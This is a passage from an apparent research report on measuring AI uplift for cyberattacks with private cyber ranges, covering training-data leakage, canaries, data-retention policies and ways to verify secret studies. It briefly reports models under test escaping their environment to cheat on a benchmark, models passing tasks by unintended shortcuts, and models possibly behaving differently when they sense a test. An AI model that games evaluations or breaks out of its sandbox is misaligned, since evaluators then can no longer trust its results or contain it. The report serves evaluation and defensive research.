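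Finally, an agent with instructions for the separate attacks tried to carry out each chain from beginning to end. The researchers kept a range only if the agent succeeded. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed, covering 287 different attack chains in networks of four sizes.

Building and testing a candidate took 16.2 minutes on average, or 26 minutes of machine time for every range kept, which is far faster than a human designer could work. These times exclude the one-off work of preparing the packages, and the researchers give no cost in money.

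The ranges have serious limits for an uplift trial. They contain no Windows domains, so they cannot replace GOAD, and every chain is a straight line of three attacks. Ghanem had earlier criticised automatically generated ranges for lacking a coherent story, in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. That criticism seems to apply here too, because the extra machines RangeFactory adds to enlarge a network play no part in the attack.

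Only the combinations of flaws are new. Every flaw is public, so a model may have read about all of them. Most of what it read would be technique knowledge, because real companies run the same faulty software. In the study, Kimi-K3, the best of the four models tested, completed 15.4 per cent of the ranges when given only the entry address and the goal, and 55.7 per cent when also given the network's layout, the flaw on each target and the necessary credentials. A walkthrough would supply all of this and the attack commands, so if a range of this kind leaked, the walkthrough could plausibly raise a model's success rate by 40 percentage points or more.

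The researchers are releasing the attack instructions and logs under a controlled, research-only policy. Anyone who wants an unpublished range should generate a new one with this kind of system and keep the output private, rather than reuse one from the study.

Liu and colleagues chose to publish everything. Their AgentCyberRange has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities between them. Some of the networks include antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, did best of the six systems tested, completing 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1 per cent of the web tasks. More specific hints raised these figures to 46.3 and 33.0 per cent.

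The systems in the study presumably had no walkthroughs of these networks in their training data. Later models may, because Liu and colleagues have put the setups on GitHub and the full dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The ranges are now public, like GOAD, though less famous. They could be a good starting point for an altered lab, and researchers can use them as a common test to compare models.

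### Arguments against a private range

Cost is the most obvious objection, though none of these sources gives a price for building a range by hand. If three designers worked for two months, or 120 working days in all, at $1,000 a day, the range would cost $120,000. Paying 156 participants $100 an hour for eight hours would cost about $125,000, so the range would roughly double the budget. That is a lot for a small study, but far less than the cost of a trial that compares a public and a private lab to measure the bias. Such a trial could need more than 2,000 people and would require a private range anyway.

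The range may also have a short useful life. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to keep tests difficult. In an uplift trial, though, a range stops being useful only when people without AI find it easy or its solution leaks, so it may still be usable in trials after it is no longer useful for comparing models.

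A more serious objection is that a new attack chain may not work. Jiang and colleagues examined 200 of their candidates. All the machines and services were running correctly in 190, but an agent could complete the attack in only 120 of those, even after retrying the failures. The other 70 would have passed an ordinary equipment check. Some of them may have been solvable, since a different model completed 12 of 150 attacks that the first had failed to complete. Human designers who plan a chain as a whole would probably make fewer mistakes, but AISI's setup error shows that expert teams make them too.

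Testing a chain does not rule out shortcuts either. Jiang and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves that one route exists, not that it is the only one. Thousands of users have searched GOAD for other routes, but nobody has done this for a private range. A private range therefore needs a script that runs the full attack and a tester who has not seen the design, even more than an altered lab does.

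The lack of a human baseline matters less in an uplift trial than in a test of models alone, because the control arm provides one. But the organisers learn the result only after they have spent the money. A small pilot helps, but it can mislead. If 20 per cent of people can solve the range, a pilot with ten people has an 11 per cent chance of producing no successes. Counting completed steps gives more information from the same ten people.

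Organisers can also adjust the difficulty without changing the attack chain. In RangeFactory, increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered Kimi-K3's success rate from 60.8 to 50.2 per cent and raised the typical number of tool calls from 104 to 177. People may react to the extra machines differently from the model, so such a change needs its own pilot.

Builders may reuse familiar patterns, which makes a range less new than it looks. SpecterOps, for example, calls its scenarios the "greatest hits" of its work for clients. Reusing patterns from client work is mostly an advantage, because a trial should include routes that work in many real companies, and a model that has learned such a route would help a real attacker. The concern is that a designer may borrow an arrangement from a published training lab, perhaps without noticing. A second expert who knows the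 popular labs should compare the new attack chain with theirs before anyone builds it.

Designers who use AI to plan a range have a related problem, because the model may produce the kind of network it would predict. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to construct their ranges and then tested it on them. It did worse than two of the other three models, so building the ranges gave it no overwhelming advantage. It might have done even worse on ranges built by another model, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. It is safest to keep the model being tested out of the design work.

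Finally, outsiders cannot rerun a trial held on a private range, and results from two such ranges are hard to compare. A model that gives 20 points of uplift on one range may be better than a model that gives 30 points on a range that happens to suit AI. AISI can compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it ran both on the same network, but an outside team with its own private range cannot add a third model to that comparison.

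These objections are strongest when the range is prepared in a hurry or the result does not matter much. They don't outweigh the main advantage, because only an unpublished range addresses the problem of a remembered order of steps while leaving the control arm free to use the web. A thoroughly rearranged public lab comes close, but that much change makes it nearly a private range.

### Which target to use for which purpose

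A renamed copy of a public lab is enough for a pilot that tests the instructions, the software or the scoring. A pilot that sets the time limit has to use the real range, with people who will not take part in the trial.

Comparing models is less demanding than measuring uplift in one respect. Suppose that two AI arms use models A and B and share a control arm. Subtracting one measured uplift from the other removes the control arm, which leaves

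measured difference = true difference + (m for A − m for B)

where m is again the number of points that published solutions add to an AI arm. Walkthroughs read by the control arm no longer matter, but a model that remembers more of the lab has an unfair advantage. This will often be the newer one, because more walkthroughs existed when its developer trained it. A sensible plan is to run the models on an open benchmark, so that others can check the scores, and repeat the comparison on unpublished ranges. If no people are involved, many generated ranges are better than one elaborate network. Even with 287 attack chains, Jiang and colleagues put a cautious margin of 8 percentage points either way on each model's score.

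When a company argues that a model is safe to release because it gives attackers little help, the dangerous error is an uplift figure that is too low. Memorisation by the model pushes the figure up, so a low result on a public lab can still be convincing, provided that the control arm had no walkthrough and no earlier practice on the lab. Both conditions are hard to verify, so a private range is the better choice. The range must also work, because a broken attack chain would produce a low figure that wrongly supports the company's claim. The report should give the success rate in each arm, so that readers can spot a ceiling effect. The claim should rest on the upper end of the margin of error, because in a trial with 78 people in each arm, a true uplift of 17 percentage points could be measured as only 3.

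A claim that a model gives attackers a great deal of help normally requires a private range, because the main risk is overstating that help. A public lab could support the claim if the control arm had the walkthrough and the AI arm still did much better, but few labs are so hard that people keep failing with a walkthrough. How long to wait for better evidence depends on how the claim will be used. A developer deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards can reasonably act on a high figure from a public lab and confirm it later, since a false alarm does less harm than a delay. A regulator who wants to use the figure as a threshold for other companies' models should wait for the private range.

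## Keeping a private range from leaking

Running a trial on a private range exposes it to the people who build it, the participants, and the companies whose software the AI arm uses. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato point out that a secret test set stays out of training data only while it remains isolated. Even if each of 157 participants, the number in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the solution, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one did.

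If a participant leaks the solution during the trial, later participants may hear it, which can change the result. A leak into training data can affect only future trials, since the model being tested has already been trained. Organisers who will never reuse the range can therefore worry mainly about leaks by participants.

### Builders and participants

Designers and contractors know the solution before the trial begins. Their confidentiality agreement should cover the design and the attack scripts, and forbid reusing the attack chain in other products. It should also state which AI accounts they may use, because a chat that helped to plan the range contains much of the design. An agreement deters leaks but cannot undo them, so it also helps to limit how many people know the full solution. For example, someone can install the Windows servers without knowing how the weaknesses connect. The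 chain's designer and tester do need the full solution, and they should store it separately from the range, on a system that records who opens it.

Participants may post a solution or describe it to a friend who has not yet taken part. They should also sign an agreement not to share solutions, but write-ups of active Hack The Box machines appear online despite the company's ban, so organisers should expect some participants to break the agreement. Organisers can also avoid explaining the full solution at the end, so that participants who got stuck have less to reveal.

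The simplest way to stop people from passing on solutions during the trial is to test everyone at once. If there are too few copies of the range for that, the organisers can stagger the sessions and put people who have practised together, such as members of the same contest team, in the same one. Each session should include equal numbers from both arms. Suppose that 20 per cent of the control arm and 35 per cent of the AI arm would normally succeed, but a quarter of the people in the second session have heard enough to be certain of success. Success rates in that session rise to 40 per cent for the control arm and 51 per cent for the AI arm. With both arms split equally between the two sessions, the measured uplift falls only from 15 percentage points to about 13. But if the whole AI arm went first and the whole control arm second, their success rates would be 35 and 40 per cent, and the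 model would appear to make people worse at hacking.

Giving each participant a copy with different names and passwords also helps trace leaks, because a user name that turns up online shows which copy leaked. But an earlier participant can still tell a friend the order of the steps. Rearranging the attack chain for each session would prevent this, though it could make some sessions harder than others.

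### The AI arm's sessions

People using a chatbot paste in scan results, user names and error messages. An agent such as Claude Code sends the output of its commands to the model automatically. The log of a successful session therefore contains most of a walkthrough, along with the failed attempts.

According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), that log can end up with the model's provider, in the agent program's own records, or in other services used for monitoring or debugging. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, different companies made the agent program and the model, so organisers who copy that set-up need to check both.

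The CAI Dataset shows that at least one company, Alias Robotics, collects such sessions as training material. The company designed CAI, its free program for running AI hacking agents, from the start to collect data. CAI sends the company a log of every session unless the user opts out. Between March 2025 and May 2026 it gathered 230,935 logs containing 26 million prompts, from 123 countries. The company supplies parts of the collection to partner organisations and selected customers.

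The prompts include the names of servers in Active Directory practice labs, such as srvdc01.rootme.local. Mayoral-Vilches recommends removing flags, passwords for online services, public network addresses and other sensitive details before training. However, the logs are valuable because they record what people tried, what failed and what they did next, and removing the flags would leave that sequence in place. A trial team should therefore read the data policy of any agent program it installs and turn off data collection before the first pilot.

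Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only a model running on the user's own computers can keep sessions confidential. His company has its own cybersecurity models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for models that organisers can download. Organisers can't run the model themselves in a trial of a leading commercial model available only through its developer or a cloud company.

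### What OpenAI and Anthropic do with session data

Whether an AI company may train on users' data depends more on the type of account than on the company. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid the company to train on customers' content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who turn on Development Partner Mode, so organisers should check that it is off.

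Personal accounts are riskier. OpenAI trains on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*, which last checked the terms in May 2026. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on personal chats and coding sessions if the user agrees. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, and a hacking session could easily be flagged. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out later does not remove the data from models already trained.

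| Account | Does the company train on sessions? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Only if the customer opts in | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the customer sets (90 days or more) |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | About 30 days, or not at all for eligible customers |
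| Claude, personal | If the user allows it, or for safeguards if flagged | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, business or API | Only if the customer opts in | At least 30 days, with a temporary exception for some Fable customers |

The 30-day rule in the last row comes from Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It applies to Anthropic's most capable models and overrides earlier agreements not to keep data. Anthropic introduced the rule because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic keeps data for longer during a safety investigation, and under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, approved staff can read flagged conversations. A trial in which dozens of people use Claude to attack a network could easily trigger such a review. The organisers should tell Anthropic about the trial in advance and ask who would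 see the sessions.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that business customers objected to the rule. Anthropic is now introducing a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until it is available, eligible customers may use the Fable models without data retention for their "own internal business applications". It is unclear whether a trial with outside participants qualifies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

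Organisers should forbid personal accounts and provide business accounts under a contract that bans training on the trial's data and sets a retention period. A control participant who secretly asks a personal chatbot for help spoils the comparison and may leak the range. If the provider keeps nothing, the organisers must record the sessions themselves. The contract's main limitation is that organisers cannot inspect the provider's training data to check that it has kept its promise.

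### Code repositories and the published paper

A range's build recipe is code, which programmers usually keep in an online repository. One wrong setting, or a contractor's copy on a personal account, can make it public. The recipe should therefore contain no real passwords or flags, and should read them from a separate secret file when it builds each copy. If someone commits a password by mistake, it stays in the repository's earlier versions even after they delete the file. Angulo and colleagues include such version histories among the places where an AI agent can find answers during a test.

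The solutions should also be kept on a system that the test network cannot reach. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test reached outside their environment to try to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Finally, researchers can give the solution away in their own paper, as Meta's did by printing the passwords and decisive steps for both of their target machines. Screenshots and quoted chats can also reveal it. The researchers should replace the names with invented ones and ask someone who knows the solution to read the draft. Changing the names does not hide the route if the paper describes each step in order. The researchers could report only that a participant reached "step 4 of 9", but readers would then struggle to judge whether the task was realistic. They can publish the missing details once the range is retired.

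### Canary strings

The canary strings that Happe and Cito recommend are too long to appear anywhere by chance. They can show that a model has probably trained on a text, and they can also keep the text out of training, because a developer can discard every document that contains one.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character canary. Its detection program looks first for an exact copy in a model's output, then for near matches, since a model may change a character or leave off the end. The researchers put the same canary in their public code and in every item of their private test set. A model that reproduces it is therefore proof of a private leak only if the model's developer never had access to the public code, which few developers could prove. Using a different string in each place, such as the design documents, each participant's copy and the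 draft paper, is better because a reproduced string then also shows where the leak began.

Canaries work as a filter only if developers look for them, and nobody can make them look. A company that buys session logs may not even know that the logs contain canaries. A canary in the design documents won't appear in the AI arm's sessions. Putting one in the login message would mark those sessions, but it might also signal that they are a test, which could change the model's behavior.

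Canaries also do not survive paraphrase. A participant who writes a blog post from memory will describe the attack and leave out the meaningless string. Developers also sometimes paraphrase training documents. For *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword cybersecurity texts, because varied wording helps models learn the content, and trained on more than 230,000 of the reworded texts. A leaked walkthrough could lose its canary in the same way and still teach the solution. A model's failure to reproduce a canary is therefore weak evidence that the range is still secret.

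### Filtering by word sequences

Developers can also remove test material from their training data by comparing the wording of the two. Ovadia and colleagues collected the questions and answers from the benchmarks they planned to test their models on. They ignored capital letters and punctuation, listed every sequence of 13 consecutive words, about 467,000 in all, and removed any training sample that contained at least one of them. Together with earlier checks on the source documents, this removed about 3.8 per cent of the samples.

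Suppose a range's written solution contains the sentence "Log in to the file server as the backup user and open the script." It has 14 words, so it contains two 13-word sequences. The filter would remove a training document that copied the sentence, but it would keep one saying "The backup account works on the file server, and the script there has a password." It would also miss a bare list of the solution's user names and passwords in a new order, although these may be the most useful facts in the solution.

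Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss paraphrased material and recommend also testing on privately built benchmarks. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on reworded test questions that such filters miss, scored as well as GPT-4. *Legal-R1* (2026), which describes an AI system for legal questions, reduces the problem by checking source texts for shared 20-word sequences before a model rewrites them. This check doesn't help with a participant's blog post that was already a paraphrase, because it only deals with the developer's own paraphrasing.

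A leak that gets past these filters may become more prominent in the training data, because developers also select texts for quality. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, into a sample of 100,000 documents, nearly all from the web, and ranked the full set with four quality filters. Keeping only the top 5 per cent as ranked by one of the four would make a benchmark question about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training data. A clear, instructive walkthrough might also rank highly, though the experiment did not test one.

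A developer cannot filter out the solution to a private range if it has never seen the text. Mayoral-Vilches advises users of the CAI Dataset to remove anything that overlaps with four named public benchmarks, but a secret range cannot be on such a list. If the organisers send the solution to every developer for filtering, they create several new ways for it to leak.

A partial answer is to send codes to the developer instead of the solution's text. A cryptographic hash function converts each 13-word sequence into a code that is impractical to turn back into words. The developer can compute the same codes for its training data and remove any matches without reading the solution. This would catch only copied documents, and the developer would have to agree to do it. For most trials, keeping the sessions out of training data is better protection.

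### When to retire a range

No safeguard lasts indefinitely, so the organisers should log every exposure from the first day of design. Each entry should include the date, who saw which parts of the range, and which AI service and type of account they used. If nobody knows whether a company kept a session, the organisers should write "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues also allow in their form for reporting contamination.

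The log makes it easier to judge each new model. Suppose the first contractor began work in January 2027 and the trial took place in June. A model whose training data end in December 2026 cannot have learned the range from any of these people, even if the organisers test it a year later. If a model's data end in December 2027, the organisers are relying on every safeguard having worked.

The organisers should repeat the recall tests on each new model before using the range with it. The tests also expose the range, because pasting in a scan sends part of it to the provider, so the organisers should run them through the same business accounts and log them. They should retire the range at once if a model reproduces a canary or uses a password before finding it, or if someone publishes the solution. Even if the results are clean, they should not use the range indefinitely, because the tests can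 miss a model's memory of the order of steps.

It is therefore sensible to set a retirement date before the first trial, when nobody is yet tempted to put off paying for a replacement. None of these sources gives a standard period. A cautious rule is to stop using the range for important uplift claims once the models being tested have training data from after the first trial, even if no leak is known. This could mean replacing the range every year or so, which is expensive. Organisers who expect to test several generations of models could design two ranges at the start and keep one unused, so that it cannot leak through the first trial's participants or AI sessions.

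## Letting others check a study whose range is secret

While a range is secret, a trial's readers cannot install the range and attack it themselves. How much this matters depends on whether they want to recompute the results from the trial's data, repeat the trial on the same range with new participants, or see if the model gives a similar uplift on a different range.

| Check | Problems it can reveal | What the outsider needs |
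|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results | Mistakes in the calculations, or a conclusion that depends on one debatable choice in the analysis | Each participant's arm, scores and times, and the analysis code |
| Repeat the trial on the same range | A result due to chance, or to the way the first team ran the trial | A working copy of the range, the instructions, the scoring rules and the same model |
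| Repeat the finding on a different range | A result peculiar to one network | The kinds of technique, the difficulty, the time limit, the web rules and the participants' experience |

A team can keep its range secret and still publish its data and code, because other researchers need the range only to repeat the study on it. Recomputing the results can catch errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. When other researchers reanalysed social and behavioural studies in their own way, 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent came close to the original figures. Studies that collected new data typically found effects less than half as large as the original ones. According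 to the guidelines, results on one kind of check barely predict results on another, so a trial whose calculations are correct may still have a finding that nobody can repeat.

A study is easiest to repeat on the same targets for whoever owns them. Sperisen and colleagues reused the challenges from the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, but this was not an independent repeat, because both studies came from the research organisation RAND. It also did not measure uplift again, because it tested AI agents without participants. Other organisations can still test a finding on different targets, even if everyone keeps their targets secret. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran their own private cyber tests and found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Because the result appeared in two separate sets of tests, a quirk of one set is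 less likely to explain it.

### An open study and a closed one

Happe and Cito published nearly everything from their attacks on GOAD, including their program, raw logs, analysis scripts, and a reproducibility report that gives the exact version of GOAD's code they installed. Anyone can recompute the results from the logs alone, using a ready-made software package that needs no network connection. The logs show, for example, that the six runs by o1 and GPT-4o averaged about 46 rounds of planning and $23 each.

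Repeating the attacks is harder, even though the lab is public. It takes a computer with at least 48 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of disk space. Microsoft had stopped offering one program that GOAD's recipe installs, so the researchers had to remove it. They couldn't hand out finished copies of the machines because the Windows trial licences expire. Repeating the attacks also depends on OpenAI still offering the same versions of its models. These difficulties seem to be common. USC ISI's *even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* describes a 2026 study of security research materials that already had a "results reproduced" badge. The study found that the materials could be made significantly easier for other researchers to reuse.

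Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, could share much less. They tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, while a program called Lore attacked it. They write that they can't make the network or Lore public, but they released the data from all 134 two-hour sessions, including the security alerts and the activity logs of Lore and the simulated office workers. They also released some of the source code, including the simulator in which they trained the defenders.

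Outsiders can use these data to recompute how well each defender did. They can also run the researchers' interface on the saved alerts, but a defender's actions then have no effect because the attack has already happened. So they can't find out whether a better defender would have stopped Lore on that network. Similarly, logs from an uplift trial record what the model suggested and what the participant did next, but not how the participant would have done with another model.

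The attacker's log is useful for finding mistakes, though. Lore malfunctioned in some early rounds, and the researchers thought their defenders were blocking it. They noticed the problem only when a defender that did nothing did equally well. An outsider with Lore's log could look for such failures. The equivalent in an uplift trial is a log of the solution script running on each participant's copy of the range, which would show that the attack chain worked on the day.

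The paper also includes a map of the network, the machines' names and some of their addresses. This does little harm in a study of automated defenders, but a trial team that did the same would give away instance knowledge, even if it withheld access to the network.

### Descriptions and redacted logs

A team reveals the least when it describes the range by its number of steps and kinds of technique, without names. AISI describes The Last Ones this way. Aguirre and colleagues summarise their challenges as three attack chains involving network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Readers can judge from such a description whether the task resembles a real attack, but they have to trust the team's word that the attack chain works.

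A description detailed enough for others to rebuild the range would reveal too much. In their review of 18 testbeds, Happe and Cito found that some unreleased ones could be rebuilt because the papers listed their publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Other papers gave only rough categories of attack, which limits how far anyone can reproduce the testbeds. A trial team should aim for something between the two, such as a list of techniques in alphabetical order. Nine different techniques could be used in 362,880 orders, but most of these make no sense as an attack, so an expert might still guess much of the route.

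Others can recompute the uplift from a table with one row per participant that lists the person's arm, experience, steps completed and time for each step. The table reveals nothing about the range except the number of steps and how hard each one was. Participants in small groups may still be recognisable, so the team may have to merge some categories of experience.

Full session logs allow many more checks but contain most of a walkthrough. A team can replace each name and password with its own label, such as "password 3", and use that label throughout. Readers can then see whether the model used a password before finding it, but they can also still see the order of the steps. It would be safer to publish only a table showing when each password first appeared and when someone first used it, and to share the logs only with named reviewers.

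A study's owner can also give the logs only to people who ask for them. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes 2.8 terabytes of data from 20 skilled attackers, who each spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. Researchers apply to a named contact for the data. The owner then knows who has the logs and can set conditions. But critics may doubt that an owner with a stake in the result will give them the same access as its friends.

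### A public sister range

A team can also build two ranges of equal difficulty, keep one secret and publish the other. Outsiders can then install the published range, look for shortcuts and run their own trial on it. This shows how the team designs and scores its networks, though it doesn't prove that the secret range is sound. No team appears to have done this for a published cyber uplift trial.

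The published sister range should use similar techniques in a different order, because otherwise its walkthrough would also solve the secret range. Even with that change, it still reveals the designers' habits, and building both ranges could cost nearly twice as much as building one.

The team also has to show that the two ranges are equally hard. It could ask people who won't take part in the trial to attack both ranges without AI, with half of them starting on each, and compare the percentage of steps they complete. Finding no significant difference would not be enough. If the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a test with 20 people has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

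An equivalence test, which the 33 guidelines suggest for claims that an effect is small or absent, avoids this mistake. The team first decides how large a gap it can tolerate, say 10 points. It then calls the ranges matched only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the ranges really are equal, it needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 54 people

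The 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly accepting a 10-point gap at 5 per cent, and the 1.282 sets the chance of passing at 80 per cent. If the team compared only how many people reached the final goal, it would need about 180 people, assuming a 30 per cent success rate and a correlation of 0.5 between the two ranges. With a tolerance of 15 points in the steps completed, it would need only about 24, but readers might not accept such a loose match.

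Two ranges that are equally hard for people without AI may not be equally hard for people with it, so the team should also run several models alone on both ranges before publishing the sister. If these models do equally well on both ranges but a model released after publication does much better on the sister, the newer model has probably learned the published solution. The gap between its two results is an estimate of how much the solution helps, which anyone who still runs trials on public labs can use.

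### A mix of public and private tasks

CAISI uses a variant that takes less work. CVE-Bench is a benchmark in which a model has to attack software with a known vulnerability. CAISI's non-public version combines some of the public tasks with private ones. In principle, outsiders can run the public tasks and compare scores. Agreement would suggest that CAISI runs the tests properly, but it wouldn't show the quality of the private tasks.

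The public tasks also let the owner benefit from other people's fixes. When CAISI searched its transcripts, it found several tasks that models had passed without using the intended vulnerability. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. CVE-Bench's developers had meanwhile closed loopholes in the public version, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

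This arrangement suits a collection of separate tasks better than a single network. If a team published the first four steps of a nine-step attack chain, everyone in the control arm could look them up. A trial could instead use one short public lab and one private range, and report uplift separately for each.

### Named reviewers and custodians

Some questions about a secret range can be answered only by someone who has seen it. A few reviewers, bound by a confidentiality agreement, could run the solution script, look for shortcuts, compare the public description with the network and check a sample of scores against the logs. A few more people would then know the solution. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers, who should therefore publish their names, findings and any ties to the team or the model's developer.

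Security conferences already provide part of this system. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their data, code and other research materials publicly and permanently, or have their paper rejected. The conference's call for artifacts allows exceptions for confidentiality agreements, licences and ethical concerns, but authors must still share whatever the exception does not cover. A committee then reviews the materials. A trial team could therefore withhold its range for a good reason, but that reason would rarely cover its analysis code.

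Unlike a reviewer, a custodian keeps the range and runs it for others. A second team could bring its own participants to the custodian and repeat the trial on the same range without receiving the design. The custodian has to be independent of AI developers, and somebody has to pay it to keep old machines working.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of part of this arrangement. The research institute AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret test prompts belonging to another organisation, MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

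The pilot also hid the prompts from Google by using a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint, then send in the model and the prompts over encrypted connections. The enclave then outputs the results and shuts down.

In an uplift trial, an enclave could stop the model's developer from seeing the AI arm's sessions. But the pilot used a small model on a single chip, while a trial needs a leading model that dozens of people can use for hours. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next step. The pilot also required some trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. Even a perfect enclave would prove only which software ran, not that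 the range was realistic or that its attack chain worked.

### A fingerprint published in advance

Readers may suspect that a team changed the range or the scoring after seeing the results. The team can remove much of this doubt by publishing a cryptographic hash of its files before the trial. Any change to the files would produce a different hash, so once the team releases them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they are the originals. The team should add a long random string, called a salt, to the files before hashing them, so that nobody can test guesses about their contents.

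*TOPO* (2024) applies the idea to the analysis. Before running it, researchers hash their code and input files separately, combine the two hashes into one, and publish the result with a digital signature. If no results follow, others can ask the researchers what happened, because the signature identifies them. A trial team could publish a signed hash of its analysis code before recruiting anyone, and add the hash of the data when the last session ends.

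A fingerprint of the files reveals nothing useful about them, but it proves only that they have not changed. The range may still be broken, or the team may have registered several versions and later shown only the best. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate how much secret repeat attempts help an owner hide bad test items. If 10 of 1,000 secret items are bad and the owner must reveal a random tenth of them, the owner escapes detection 35 per cent of the time. With five secret attempts, that rises to 88 per cent.

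Their protocol, NoCherry, makes the trick harder. The owner registers a hash of every item with several independent servers under a name agreed beforehand, and each server accepts only one registration under that name. A public source of random numbers that nobody controls then determines which items the owner must reveal. The protocol suits large collections. If 100 of 1,000 software-generated ranges were broken, revealing 30 at random would expose at least one broken range about 96 per cent of the time, and the other 970 would stay secret.

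A team with a single range has no spare one to disclose, but it could use the method on its session logs and show a random sample only to reviewers. If someone had altered 8 of 156 logs, a random sample of 16 would include at least one of them about 59 per cent of the time, rising to over 99 per cent with 40 altered logs. The method is therefore good at finding widespread manipulation but could easily miss a few changed scores, which could matter in a small trial.

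### A release schedule for one trial

These options work best together, because most of what must stay secret during a trial can be published afterward. The schedule below is for an invented trial with 156 participants, a nine-step private range and a sister range.

| Stage | What the team makes public | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration, May 2027 | The main outcome, number of participants, web rules and analysis code; the number of steps and kinds of technique; salted hashes of the range, solution scripts and scoring rules | The files and the salts |
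| Just before the trial, June 2027 | The reviewers' names and their statement that the attack chain works and the description is accurate | Their detailed notes |
| During the trial, June 2027 | Any change to the plan, with its date and reason | All results |
| Paper, October 2027 | Success rates in each arm, the table with one row per participant, the exact model version, and the sister range with its solution and matching tests | The secret range and the full session logs |
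| Retirement, October 2028 | The range's recipe, solutions, scoring rules and salts; logs with personal details removed | The participants' identities and anything unsafe to release |

Preregistration means recording a study's plan publicly before collecting any data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a preregistered uplift trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Because the plan was public, readers can check whether the researchers chose the main outcome before they saw this result. Researchers using a secret range should also state in the plan when they will retire the range, and promise to publish the uplift whatever it turns out to be.

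By October 2027 outsiders can recompute the uplift and run their own trial on the sister range. A year later they can check the hashes, install the original range and look for shortcuts the reviewers missed. They probably can't repeat the trial exactly, because the model may no longer be available and newer models may soon have learned the solution. Companies withdraw old software, so the team should archive the installation files along with the recipe to make even a partial repeat possible. If the solution leaks early, the team has little reason to wait for the planned release date.

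### The disagreement over secrecy

Supporters of open science object that outsiders can't trust a test they can't inspect. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) argues that independent researchers need to verify the scores that leading AI companies report, and proposes a public system for committing to answers before revealing them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares a study that shares nothing to a black box and recommends weaker claims when others can verify less. The objection is most serious when the range's owner has a stake in the result. A company could report low uplift from its own model on a range with a broken attack chain, and outsiders couldn't tell. Government institutes and academics have less obvious interests, but they too may prefer a striking result.

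Many evaluators reply that a published test soon stops measuring what it was built to measure. Happe and Cito expect every public testbed to end up in training data. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. They cite another that found contamination inflates larger models' scores more, which suggests the problem will get worse.

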